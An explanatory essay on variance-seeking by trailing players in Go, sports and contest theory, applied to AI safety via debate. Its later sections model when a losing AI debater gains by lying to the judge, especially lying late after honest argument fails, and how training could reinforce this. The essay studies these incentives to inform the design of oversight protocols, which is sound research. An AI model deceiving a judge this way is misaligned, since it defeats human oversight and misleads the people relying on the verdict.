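# Why players who are behind take more risk when only winning counts

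## The problem: contests in which only winning counts

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Late in a game, a player who is a few points behind can play the remaining moves correctly and lose by those few points, or start a large fight, for instance by invading territory that the opponent seems to hold securely. The fight will probably fail and turn a narrow defeat into a heavy one, but it gives the player a chance of winning that correct play does not.

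The developer of KataGo, an open-source Go program, gives a numerical example of such a choice in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, writing under the username lightvector. Move X leads to a quiet endgame that the player loses by 4 points, give or take one. Move Y leads to complications that the player usually loses by a lot but occasionally wins narrowly, for an average loss of 20 points. Suppose Y wins by 1 point in one game out of twenty and loses by 21 points in the rest. Its average result is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−21) = −19.9 points, about sixteen points worse than X. Y is still the better move, because X never wins.

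The choice between X and Y is hypothetical, but lightvector also describes a trace of the same thing in KataGo's actual estimates. Passing on the first move ought to cost about 14 points. KataGo put the cost at 20. In lightvector's reading, the program's neural network expected to give away some 6 points later on, presumably in midgame fights, in return for better winning chances. KataGo is not a pure case, since it maximises a blend of winning and score, as lightvector notes further on in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*

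### Margin, win probability and variance

A player's *margin*, M, is its final score minus its opponent's, or the difference in merit where nobody keeps score. The player wins if M is above zero, so its *win probability* is P(M > 0). A player has a *win-or-lose objective* if its payoff depends only on who wins. Such a player maximises its win probability, while a player whose payoff is the margin itself maximises the average margin, E[M]. Move Y is better for the first player and much worse for the second.

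*Variance* measures how widely the possible margins spread around their average. It is the average squared distance from that average, E[(M − E[M])²]. It is at most 1 for move X and, with the numbers above, about 23 for move Y. *Variance-seeking* means choosing an option because it spreads the possible margins more widely, even if it lowers the average margin.

A *trailing agent* is a player who believes its win probability is below one half. Such a player can still be ahead on average score. In Gomoto's thread *Score mean versus probability*, on the same forum, a user called xela describes a player who wins by 50 points if an attack on a big group of stones succeeds and loses by 2 if it fails. If the attack works one time in ten, the player is ahead by 3.2 points on average but loses nine games out of ten. The same mismatch occurs at any success rate between about 4% and 50%.

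Sometimes a player can make outcomes more spread out without changing their average, which is called a *mean-preserving spread*. An article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust describes a game built from such changes. On each of ten turns, the player flips up to ten fair coins, gaining a point for every head and losing one for every tail, while the opponent collects half a point a turn and so finishes on 5. Each coin is worth zero on average. A player at 0 before the last turn is certain to lose by flipping none, but wins about 5.5% of the time by flipping all ten, since eight or more heads are enough. A player at 6 should flip none. The article's general rule is that leaders should avoid risk and players who are behind should seek risks with large potential payoffs.

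Go and chess have no built-in randomness, so the variance comes mostly from mistakes. In *How to play when you are losing*, a chess.com post, MatBobula tells the losing player to complicate the position, perhaps even with a sacrifice the player knows to be incorrect, because a confused opponent may go wrong. This kind of gamble would not work against an opponent who never made mistakes.

These contests are also *zero-sum*, meaning that any increase in one side's probability of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Risk that helps the trailing side therefore hurts the leader, who has an interest in avoiding it.

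### Debate between AI systems

Debate is a method for training or overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, because people can train a system by judging its answers only as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. For harder questions, a second system could look for flaws and point them out to a human judge.

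Two *debaters* see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit. The *judge*, a person or a model trained to imitate one, reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater's payoff depends only on whether it wins, so it maximises its probability of winning.

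Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this beforehand and has to rule only on the last point in dispute. If Alice had dropped Alaska halfway and proposed Hawaii, she should have lost, because a debater who switches arguments concedes. So a debater whose answer is in trouble cannot swap it for a better one and can take risks only in choosing its next argument.

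Training uses self-play, in which one model can argue both sides. As the model gets better at finding flaws, it needs answers that withstand its own criticism. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself, and Irving and colleagues describe it as a debate model in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Go was therefore a natural place for them to look for problems too.

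The method rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The method's designers hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone). They say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

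Their own experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of an image. With random pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. The liar won on the other 11.1%, or on 14.8% in a version with four pixels. When the liar did not have to commit, its share in the four-pixel version rose to 40.3%. These figures slightly overstate the liar's chances, because a search algorithm with full access to the judge tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win if any of them succeeded. Still, lying usually failed but sometimes worked, which gives a debater who is otherwise sure to lose a reason to try it.

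Later theory keeps the zero-sum structure. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the first debater's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its case, and the second debater's is one minus that probability. These payoffs add up to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change either debater's incentives. Where a protocol of this kind works, the debater defending a true claim has a strategy that wins with probability at least c whatever the other side does, so no gamble against that strategy can win with probability above 1 − c. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also defines success in terms of equilibria, requiring that every equilibrium lead to correct answers on almost all questions.

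Real debaters will not play at equilibrium because, as Irving and colleagues concede, no practical system can play optimally. They call their hope that nearly optimal debaters will also be honest "far from a solid argument". A gamble can then succeed if the honest side misses the refutation or the judge fails to follow it.

### The 2018 claim about variance

In two short paragraphs near the end of their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues observe that a Go player who believes they are behind has a motive to increase the variance of the game, for example by starting a large fight. This lowers the player's expected score but improves their chance of winning. Irving and colleagues expect the same effect in any debate with a binary verdict.

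They think this risk-taking can help as well as harm. A losing debater may look for subtle arguments that have some chance of proving important, and if one of them is sound, the judge learns something that a more complacent debater would have left out. But misleading the judge, or lying outright, may also increase variance. The lie may succeed, or it may end in *exposure*, where the opponent or the judge discovers it and the debater loses a debate it expected to lose anyway. As a possible remedy, they mention a *graded payoff*, which varies with the margin or with the judge's score instead of only with the verdict. Such a score might be the judge's *credence*, the probability the judge assigns to one side being right.

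This is an argument by analogy, with no experiment or proof behind it, and the analogy is loose. Anyone can count the margin at the end of a Go game, but the margin in a debate is only the judge's sense of how much stronger one case was, and usually nobody records it. Fighting in Go is also within the rules whatever the player's motive, while lying in a debate defeats the purpose of holding one.

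Two features of the original design ought to make desperate debaters rarer. First, debaters choose their own answers. *AI safety via debate* stresses that no one is forced to lie, since both debaters may argue for the same thing and neither has to start out on the wrong side. Second, debaters are rewarded for admitting ignorance if they can show that it is justified, so a debater with no good answer has an alternative to bluffing. This reward needs care, because debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. Experiments often remove the free choice of answer on purpose. The MNIST test made one player honest and the other a liar from the start, although its designers thought the best equilibrium was two honest agents. Such a design puts one debater behind in every game, which makes the effect easier to study but makes the experiment a poor guide to how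 often it would arise otherwise.

Debate needs an opponent with a reason to object, so removing the contest altogether would not obviously help. Irving and colleagues warn that if the payoff rewarded both debaters for acting honestly, the two could collude on lies that sound consistent, since nobody has a prior definition of honesty to check them against.

### Gambling, chasing losses and playing badly

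A player who takes a wild risk when behind may have calculated that it helps. There are at least two other explanations, and which one is right affects how well changing the payoff would change the behaviour.

One explanation is a taste for risk that losses bring on. *Prospect Theory*, the classic account by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979), says that people give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable, compared with certain ones. This is part of the reason they tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will gamble to escape a sure loss. In Tversky and Kahneman's later version (1992), the function that gives the value of an outcome is concave for gains and convex and steeper for losses. Convexity means, for example, that losing $200 feels less than twice as bad as losing $100, so a coin toss between losing $200 and losing nothing looks better than a certain loss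 of $100, though the average loss is the same. The economist Collins, in *Prospect theory*, calls the switch from caution over gains to risk over losses the reflection effect, and adds that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

People who are behind also take more risk outside contests. Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, found in experiments with real money that people who had already lost were especially drawn to gambles that offered a chance to break even. Lambrecht (2023), in *More skill, less bias?*, describes chasing as well known in investment and gambling. People there generally win or lose amounts of money, not a contest, so a win-or-lose objective cannot explain their chasing. In a contest, however, breaking even and the threshold for winning are often both at a margin of zero, so a player trying to get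 even and a player trying to win can make the same move.

The other explanation is that the player has stopped playing sensibly. A program may evaluate lost positions wrongly because they seldom appeared in its training, or it may evaluate them correctly but have no basis for choosing between moves. Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022), in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, point out that AlphaZero may play moves that are suboptimal for the score, since a win-or-lose reward treats all winning final positions as equal. Similarly, if every move in a lost position has a win probability of zero, a win-or-lose objective ranks none above another, and the program may throw points away for no reason. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, made a series of bad moves after falling behind in the one game it lost to the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Observers can easily mistake such moves for desperate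 gambles.

The three explanations predict different things.

| Observation | Strategic variance-seeking | Taste for risk after losses | Incoherent play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability of the risky move, compared with the safe one | Higher | Higher or lower | The same or lower |
| The same player when ahead | Avoids risk | Avoids risk, or takes more after a recent gain | No turn towards safety |
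| A leader who has just lost points but still leads | Plays safe | Gambles to win them back | No pattern |
| A payoff equal to the margin | Stops paying for spread | Keeps gambling | Continues if the cause is misjudgement, stops if it is indifference |

The pattern in the second row, boldness when behind and caution when ahead, does not by itself show that players are acting strategically, because the reflection effect predicts the same pattern whenever people take a level score as their reference point. Thaler and Johnson also report a house money effect, in which people sometimes take more risk after a gain. A leader who turns reckless is therefore evidence against strategic play, but a cautious leader is consistent with both strategy and the reflection effect.

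Changing the payoff is a clearer test for people, because a strategic player has no reason to give up average margin once the margin is what counts. It is less useful for programs, because a margin payoff also gives an indifferent program a reason to care about its moves again. The wild play would therefore stop whether the cause was strategy or indifference. Programs need the test in the first row, which requires a reliable estimate of the win probability of the move the player rejected. A strong Go program can provide that estimate, but in a debate someone would have to rerun the argument many times from the same point, with and without the suspect statement, and count the verdicts.

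In records of real contests, bad moves will cluster in losing positions even if nobody gambles, because weak players are behind more often than strong ones and also make more bad moves. Researchers therefore have to compare the same player's choices when ahead and when behind. They also have to account for what the player believed at the time, since a debater who is losing without knowing it has no strategic reason to gamble.

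## Contest theory: when a gamble raises the chance of winning

Moves X and Y in Go were easy to choose between because the possible results were few and known. More often, a player can only roughly estimate a plan's average result and how far the actual result might stray from it. These two estimates are enough to approximate the probability of winning if the final margin follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation when the score is the sum of many small, separate events.

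### Win probability when the margin is normal

Suppose the margin M is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the square root of its variance. Then M = m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The player wins if M is above 0, which happens when Z is above −m/s. Because the bell curve is symmetric, this is as likely as Z falling below m/s. The win probability is therefore Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that Z falls below z. Φ(0) is one half, and Φ(z) rises with z.

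The derivative of Φ(m/s) with respect to s is −(m/s²)φ(m/s), where φ, the height of the bell curve, is always positive. The win probability therefore rises with s when m is negative, falls when m is positive, and stays at one half when m is zero.

A player who expects to lose by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10, wins with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. A gamble that doubles the standard deviation to 20 but lowers the expected margin m from −10 to −12 raises that probability to Φ(−0.6), or 27%. The same gamble lowers the win probability of a leader with m = +10 from 84% to Φ(0.4), or 66%. Most of that drop comes from the larger spread, since the leader would still fall to 69% if the gamble left m unchanged.

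How much is the gamble worth? Let S be the standard deviation with the gamble and c its average cost. The trailing player gains if (m − c)/S is greater than m/s, which rearranges to

c < |m|(S/s − 1).

In the example the limit is 10 × (2 − 1) = 10 points. A player who gives up that many expects to lose by 20 with a standard deviation of 20, and wins 16% of the time, the same as before. The limit rises with the deficit, so a player who is barely behind should give up almost no expected points for extra variance. It also grows without bound as s, the spread of the safe course, approaches zero.

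A gamble of this kind can't make the trailing player the favourite. Since m stays negative, Φ(m/S) approaches one half as S grows but never reaches it.

The theory is easier to apply to basketball than to Go, because each shot has a known value and a measurable success rate. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, considers a team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots. Both average one point per shot, but the variance is 1 for twos and 2 for threes, so the team should shoot threes when it is the underdog and twos when it is the favourite. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) draws the same conclusion from the two teams' score distributions, which the underdog wants to overlap as much as possible and the favourite as little as possible.

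In the more realistic case, the team makes only 30% of its threes, so switching to them lowers its expected score by a tenth and raises the variance by about 90%. Against an opponent who makes 55% of its twos, Skinner finds that the switch raises the team's chance of winning once the team trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession it has left, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left.

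The formula gives the same answer. Over 20 possessions, the threes lower the team's expected margin by 2 points and multiply the standard deviation of the margin by about 1.2, so they raise its chance of winning only if it would otherwise be expected to lose by more than about 10 points. The opponent's better shooting accounts for 2 of those points over the rest of the game, so the team has to be about 8 points behind already. For a team that is 12 points down with 20 possessions left, the threes raise the chance of winning only from about 1.3% to about 1.8%.

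A gamble may also become less likely to succeed the more often a player takes it, because defenders adjust. In another of Skinner's examples, the success rate of three-point shots falls steadily from 50% to 10% as the team takes more of them. A team with plenty of time left then maximises its average score by taking about 21% of its shots from three-point range. A team that is far behind with few possessions left should take more.

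### Where the normal formula goes wrong

The formula uses only the mean and the standard deviation, so it can misrank gambles that rarely succeed but succeed by a lot. Move Y, for example, has a mean of −19.9 and a standard deviation of about 4.8, a ratio of −4.15. Move X has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of at most 1. If X's standard deviation is 1, its ratio is −4 and the formula ranks it slightly above Y, although Y wins one game in twenty and X never wins.

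Skinner reports a similar failure for the "Hail Mary" in American football, a very long pass thrown in desperation. Suppose a team needs 50 yards in ten plays. It can throw 10-yard passes that succeed a quarter of the time, or 50-yard passes that succeed 2% of the time. The normal formula gives each plan about a 3.5% chance. An exact count gives the short passes 8%, because at least five must succeed, and the long passes 18%, because one is enough. Counting the winning outcomes is therefore safer for long shots than relying on the variance.

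A gamble with skewed outcomes can give a player who is behind on average a better than even chance of winning, which a symmetric gamble cannot. In xela's Go example, the player defending the big group is 3.2 points behind on average but wins nine games out of ten.

Increasing variance doesn't always help. A team that makes 70% of its shots could increase the variance of its score by missing some on purpose, because the variance of a single shot is largest at a success rate of 50%. Skinner notes, however, that a team never gains by lowering its own success rates. To help, a gamble has to turn some defeats into wins, which a deliberate miss can never do.

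### The value of a position when time remains

So far the player has chosen once and then waited for the result. In most contests play continues after the choice, so whether a gamble helps depends on how the win probability varies with the current margin. Suppose the rest of the game will change the margin by an amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10.

| Current margin | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 | +15 |
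|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 7% | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% | 93% |

Suppose a player who is 10 points behind can toss a fair coin to gain or lose 5 points. Winning the toss would raise the player's chance of winning the contest by 15 percentage points, and losing it would lower that chance by only 9. On average, the toss raises the chance from 16% to 19%, so the player should accept. A player who is 10 points ahead should decline the same toss, because it would add 9 percentage points or subtract 15, lowering the average chance from 84% to 81%.

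A curve is *convex* where it bends upwards, so that the average of two points on it lies above the curve between them, and *concave* where it bends downwards. The value of a position, meaning the probability of winning from it, is convex for the trailing side and concave for the leader. This is because a probability cannot fall below zero or rise above one, so a player who is nearly certain to lose can't be hurt much by a further setback, and one who is nearly certain to win can't be helped much by a further gain.

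This curve has the same shape as Tversky and Kahneman's value function, but it comes from the rules of the contest, so even a player with no feelings about losing would face it.

The curve bends less sharply when more time is left. If the remaining play has a standard deviation of 40 instead of 10, the coin toss at −10 raises the win probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Skinner makes a related point about strategies that a team will follow for the rest of the game. Differences in average score grow in proportion to the number of plays left, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. So even an underdog does best to maximise its average score early on, and giving up average score for more variance makes sense mainly near the end.

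Time also lets a player stop gambling after a success. Suppose a player is 10 points behind and the margin moves up and down in many small fair steps, with a standard deviation of 10 over the time remaining. If the player gambles to the end, the win probability is 16%. If the player can instead freeze the margin as soon as it rises above zero, the win probability doubles to 32%. This is because a player who keeps gambling from zero is equally likely to finish above or below it, so only half of the games that reach zero would otherwise be won.

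The opponent is now behind and wants to gamble too, so a full model has to let both players choose how much risk to take. In McNamara's (1988) *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices*, two players control how widely the margin fluctuates but not its average drift, and the winner depends only on whether the margin is positive at a fixed final time.

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, study a race with no fixed end. Each player continuously receives a payoff that rises with its lead, between a lower and an upper limit. Here too, the players' choices affect only the variance. Anderson and Cabral find an equilibrium in which patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. They also give a condition under which both players take risks while the race is close, so heavy risk-taking by both doesn't prove that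 either is desperate. Under that condition, one player soon becomes dominant.

*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives sufficient conditions for the leader in a research race to choose a safe technology and the laggard to choose a risky one. It presents this as a formal version of the intuition from sports that the side that is behind has nothing to lose.

In Anderson and Cabral's model, players can change the variance of their performance without changing its average. The model can therefore show which players want more variance, but not how much average performance a trailing player should give up to get it.

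### Bold play

In a classic problem in gambling theory, a gambler has a fortune f, between 0 and 1, and cares only about reaching 1. Ending with 0.9 is no better than ending with nothing. Each bet wins the amount staked with probability w and loses it otherwise. Because w is below one half, every bet loses money on average.

Dubins and Savage proved that the best strategy is *bold play*, which means always staking the whole fortune, f, or just the amount needed to reach the goal, 1 − f, if that is less. *Two new models for the two-person red-and-black game* offers the intuition that a shorter game gives the gambler a better chance.

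For example, suppose a gambler has £25, needs £100, and bets on red at a roulette wheel with a single zero, where w = 18/37. Under bold play, the gambler stakes £25 and, if that wins, £50. This succeeds with probability (18/37)², or 23.7%. Repeated £5 bets succeed 15.9% of the time, and repeated £1 bets only 1.3%.

The reason is that the casino takes an average of 1/37 of every pound staked. The bold gambler stakes about £49 on average and loses about £1.33. The cautious one stakes the same money repeatedly, about £877 in all, and loses nearly £24. Small bets let the casino's advantage add up until the gambler almost certainly fails, even though they feel safer. When every available gamble loses money on average, a few large bets give a better chance of success than many small ones.

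For the same reason, an underdog benefits from a shorter game. In one of Skinner's examples, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots against an opponent who makes 55%. If each side has 100 possessions, the normal formula gives the weaker team a 24% chance of winning. If the weaker team uses the full 24 seconds on each possession instead of 16, each side has only 80 possessions and the weaker team's chance rises to 26%, assuming its shooting does not suffer. A team that is already well behind should not stall, because it needs the time to catch up.

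Bold play is not always best if the chance of winning a bet depends on the gambler's fortune, even if that chance is always below one half, according to a result by Dubins cited in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. This matters for games and arguments, where the odds of a gamble change with the position. In a two-person version, however, the basic pattern still holds. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes a Nash equilibrium in which the player with unfavourable odds plays boldly and the player with favourable odds bets timidly.

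### How the leader can respond

The favourite's simplest response is to play safe. In basketball, it can take two-point shots rather than threes, and it can also reduce the variance of the opponent's score. Skinner examines deliberate fouling, which gives the opponent two free throws worth a point each instead of a chance at a two-point basket. At equal success rates, the average is the same but the variance is half as large. In his example, the opponent makes 50% of its two-point shots but 55% of its free throws, so fouling raises the fouled team's average score. The leader still benefits from fouling if its lead is not too small and not too much time remains.

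A leader can reduce the variance of the margin only so far. When the two sides' results are independent, that variance is the sum of their individual variances, so a leader who takes no risk still faces the variance the opponent creates.

A leader can protect its lead by copying the opponent's gamble, because the two then succeed or fail together and the gap between them does not change. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, gives the example of two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, each of which has to pick a type of ceramic. A material works or fails regardless of which laboratory tests it, so if both pick the same one, the leader stays ahead either way. In Cabral's model, the leader therefore wants to copy the laggard's choice, while the laggard wants to choose something different.

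Both choose at the same time, and each does worse if the other can predict its choice. Suppose the laggard is one step behind with one round left and only needs to draw level. Material A works with probability 0.6 and material B with probability 0.5. If the leader always chose A, the laggard would gain nothing by also choosing A, but with B it would catch up with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the chance that B works and A does not. If the leader always chose B, the laggard would choose A and catch up with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In equilibrium, the leader chooses A 60% of the time, the laggard chooses A 40% of the time, and the laggard catches up 12% of the time.

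The side that is behind picks the worse material more than half the time, so the leader's expected lead grows. Cabral proves that the same happens in longer races when the leader is far enough ahead and one path is only slightly better than the other. If one path is much better, both sides take it.

Sailors call this kind of copying "covering". In a race between two boats, the leader follows the other boat's course so that a change in the wind affects both alike. With more boats, the leader cannot cover them all, and Cabral notes that the best strategy becomes much more complicated. Copying also requires a gamble that both sides can take. In Go, for example, a player whose territory is invaded cannot take the invader's side of the fight.

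### Followers who give up

When gambles cost something and players can quit, a player who is behind may give up. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which two players pay a running cost for as long as they compete. At any moment, a player can advance steadily or take a risky move that makes their progress fluctuate and may be faster or slower on average. A breakthrough arrives at a random time, and whoever is ahead at that point wins the whole prize.

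In the equilibrium, a follower who has not dropped out always takes the risky move, however poor its average return. The reason is clearest when the leader advances steadily, because a follower who did the same would stay exactly as far behind, pay the running cost and never win. In the cost formula, s is then zero, so no reduction in average return is too large to accept.

In Liu's model, the follower drops out for good once the deficit passes a threshold. A worse risky move lowers this threshold, so the follower quits sooner, and a larger prize relative to the running cost raises it. If the risky move has almost no variance, even a slight deficit makes the follower leave at once.

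The leader's behaviour depends on the risky move's average return. If that return is no higher than the return from steady progress, the leader never uses the risky move. If it is much higher, both players always use the risky move. In between, the leader plays safe when the lead is small but takes risks when the follower is close to dropping out, because a lucky jump would end the contest immediately.

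Liu's follower drops out because staying costs money. Finishing a lost game of Go takes only time, and in a debate with a fixed number of turns the losing side has to keep talking. If a player can continue without paying, giving up has no advantage over a gamble with even a tiny chance of success, so we would expect the most desperate gambles in the most hopeless positions.

### Contests with more than two players

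In a contest with many entrants, a player who is average or better can still be behind. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) studies contests in which a fixed proportion of entrants win. If fewer than half win, a contestant does better with a riskier performance that is less correlated with the others'. If more than half win, the opposite is better. These remain the best choices even when all the contestants can adjust their risk.

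Suppose there are very many equally good contestants, with normally distributed results, and the top tenth win. The threshold for winning is about 1.28 standard deviations above the average. A contestant who doubles the standard deviation of their own result, without changing its average, raises their probability of winning from 10% to 26%. If nine tenths win instead, the same change lowers the probability from 90% to 74%. Whether variance helps depends on a player's expected position relative to the threshold. In a contest between two players, the threshold is the other player's result.

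Handicaps and the results of earlier rounds both move a contestant closer to the threshold or further from it. In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) conclude that a contestant should maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one. In between, moderate variability is sometimes best.

Even the leader may need to gamble when there are several rivals. In a model of competing investment funds by Chen and colleagues, trailing funds take as much risk as they can, and so does the leading fund if its lead is small. Only a fund with a large lead cuts its risk to protect that lead. This is probably because a narrow leader has to beat the luckiest of several gambling rivals, so it may still be more likely to lose than to win.

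Players may also gamble because they cannot see how the others are doing. In a model by Seel and Strack, each of n players starts with the same amount x₀, watches it fluctuate in a fair random process and decides when to stop. A player whose amount reaches zero stays there. Nobody sees anyone else's progress, and the player who stops at the highest amount wins.

Stopping immediately would be a mistake. If the others all did so, a player could gamble for a tiny gain, reach it almost certainly and win. Feng and Hobson (2018), in *Gambling in Contests with Regret*, give a short proof that in equilibrium each player's final amount X satisfies

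P(X ≤ x) = (x/(n·x₀))^(1/(n−1)) for x between 0 and n·x₀.

In the two-player equilibrium, each player's final amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and twice the starting amount x₀. A player who stops at x then wins with probability x/(2x₀). Because this probability is linear in x, no further fair gamble can raise or lower it. With more players, the equilibrium win probability is still linear, but the gambles are more extreme. With ten players, none of whom starts behind, each finishes below the starting amount 77% of the time and below a tenth of it 60% of the time.

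Feng and Hobson remark that if the players start with different amounts, some may go broke with positive probability. For example, if one of two players starts with half as much as the other, the weaker player loses everything half of the time and otherwise finishes anywhere between zero and twice the stronger player's starting amount. Overall, the weaker player wins a quarter of the time.

Feng and Hobson also add a penalty for players who lost but could have won by stopping later. The penalty has exactly the same effect as adding opponents. Players aim higher and fail more often.

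### Randomness in a game without dice

These models include chance because basketball shots sometimes miss and roulette spins are random. But in Go and chess, every position has a fixed result under perfect play, so no gamble in a lost position can beat a perfect opponent.

Some games without dice become random because the players hide their choices. Cabral's laboratories have to choose unpredictably because neither can see what the other is doing. Go and chess don't have this source of randomness, since the players move in turn and see the whole board.

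Skinner observes that an underdog wins only if it plays unusually well and its opponent plays unusually poorly. In a theoretically lost position, the underdog cannot win unless the opponent makes a mistake. Suppose a quiet continuation requires 20 easy moves from the leader, with a 0.1% chance of a decisive mistake on each. The leader then has a 2% chance of making at least one such mistake. If a complicated continuation instead requires 5 difficult moves, with a 5% chance of a decisive mistake on each, that chance rises to 23%. The complications don't change the theoretical result, but they make the leader more than ten times as likely to lose the win through a mistake.

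The trailing player will find the complicated position difficult too. But until the leader makes a decisive mistake, the trailing player's own mistakes can only worsen a position that is already lost, which makes no difference when only winning counts. After the leader's mistake, the player who was behind is winning and has to find the right moves in the position they complicated. If both players are equally likely to go wrong and the position is complicated enough for the advantage to change hands many times, each player's chance of winning approaches one half. The normal formula gives the same limit as the standard deviation becomes very large.

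The value of a gamble in such a game therefore depends on the opponent as well as the move, as do the mean and variance of its outcome. A trap that works one time in twenty against a club player might never work against a champion, so a player who misjudges the opponent will misjudge the gamble.

In a debate, both the judge and the opponent can make mistakes, so the value of a gamble, including a lie, depends on both.

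A debater can face a gamble even if the judge's errors are not random. A judge model might return the same verdict every time it reads the same transcript, but a debater who cannot predict that verdict still takes a risk, just as a laboratory does when it tests a material whose properties are fixed but unknown. If the debater knows that a certain false argument will fool the judge, using it involves no risk, and the debater has as much reason to use it when ahead as when behind.

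## Lying as a gamble for a losing debater

Suppose a debater wins with probability p if it argues honestly. If it lies instead, it wins if neither the opponent nor the judge detects the lie, which happens with probability q, and loses otherwise. A debater that cares only about winning then gains from lying whenever q is greater than p.

A lie that passes 15% of the time is a bad choice for a debater with a 50% chance of winning honestly, but it helps one with a 10% chance. A debater who is otherwise certain to lose gains from any lie that might pass. Debaters who are ahead can also gain if the lie is good enough. A debater with an 80% chance of winning honestly does better with a lie that passes 90% of the time.

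Every debater does best with the lie most likely to pass, but a losing debater has reason to lie even when its best lie is unlikely to pass. Suppose the best lie's q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50%, whatever the debater's position. A debater with p = 40% then lies in one debate out of five, and its lies pass 45% of the time on average. With p = 10%, it lies in four debates out of five, and its lies pass only 30% of the time on average. Lies from weak positions should therefore be more common and easier to catch.

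Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour wins more often, so it will favour lying in positions where lying improves the odds of winning, even if the debater never calculates p and q. The training signal is weak in the most hopeless positions, because reliably telling a 3% success rate from a 1% one takes several hundred debates with lying and several hundred without.

Whether a debater should lie also depends on when it can decide. A debater with p = 40% and q = 30% should not lie if it has to decide at the start. But suppose it can argue honestly, see whether it has convinced the judge, and still have a turn left to lie if it has not. It then wins 40% of the time honestly and 30% of the remaining 60% by lying, for a total of 58%. If a late lie is as likely to pass as an early one, a debater should lie only at the end, after honest argument has failed.

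### When exposure is not fatal

A debater can survive exposure if the judge treats the false statement as a side issue, or if its other arguments still stand. Nor does a lie that passes always win, because the opponent may have enough other points. Let a be the debater's chance of winning after a lie that passes, and b its chance after exposure, with a greater than b. The lie pays if q·a + (1 − q)·b > p, which rearranges to

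q > (p − b)/(a − b).

If a is 1 and b is 0, this is the original condition. The table gives the value q must exceed in a few other cases.

| Chance of winning after the lie | Debater with p = 10% | Debater with p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% if it passes, 0% after exposure | 10% | 50% |
| 80% if it passes, 0% after exposure | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 80% if it passes, 5% after exposure | 6.7% | 60% |

A little leniency towards exposed liars nearly halves the bar for the debater who is far behind and hardly changes it for the other debater. If b is at least as large as p, exposure leaves the debater no worse off than honesty would, and any lie is worth trying. A judge who always rules against exposed liars brings b down to zero, but this cannot deter a debater whose p is already zero. A graded payoff could deter them, because a heavy defeat would then be worse than a narrow one.

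### Objections and concessions

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe problems with debates at OpenAI in which people stood in for the AI debaters. The debaters knew some physics and argued about short, tricky physics problems before judges who knew less. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions or pretend not to understand.

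The team therefore structured the debates. Each debater states its claims, the other may object to any of them, and the debate then moves to one disputed objection. The verdict depends on who wins the last and narrowest dispute. A debater may also concede an objection, but the team could not settle what the judge should conclude from a concession.

Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. It then gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, even an unsound one. The honest debater should contest an objection only if that gives it a better chance of winning than conceding. For example, it might have an 88% chance of winning if it concedes a false but minor point, and only an 80% chance if the whole debate moves to that point. It should then concede, and a judge who reads the concession as an admission will believe something false. How the judge should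 read concessions depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how they expect the judge to read them. The team told judges to take concessions into account but was fairly sure that its instructions on how to do so were wrong.

The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies, and to rule against anyone they caught lying. It argued that honesty is the best strategy if judges prefer it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. Those strategies include arguing honestly and lying only when losing, which makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose two debaters are evenly matched and a lie passes 20% of the time. A debater who always tells the lie wins 20% of debates, but one who tells it only after honest argument has failed wins 50% + 20% × 50% = 60% of the time against an honest opponent.

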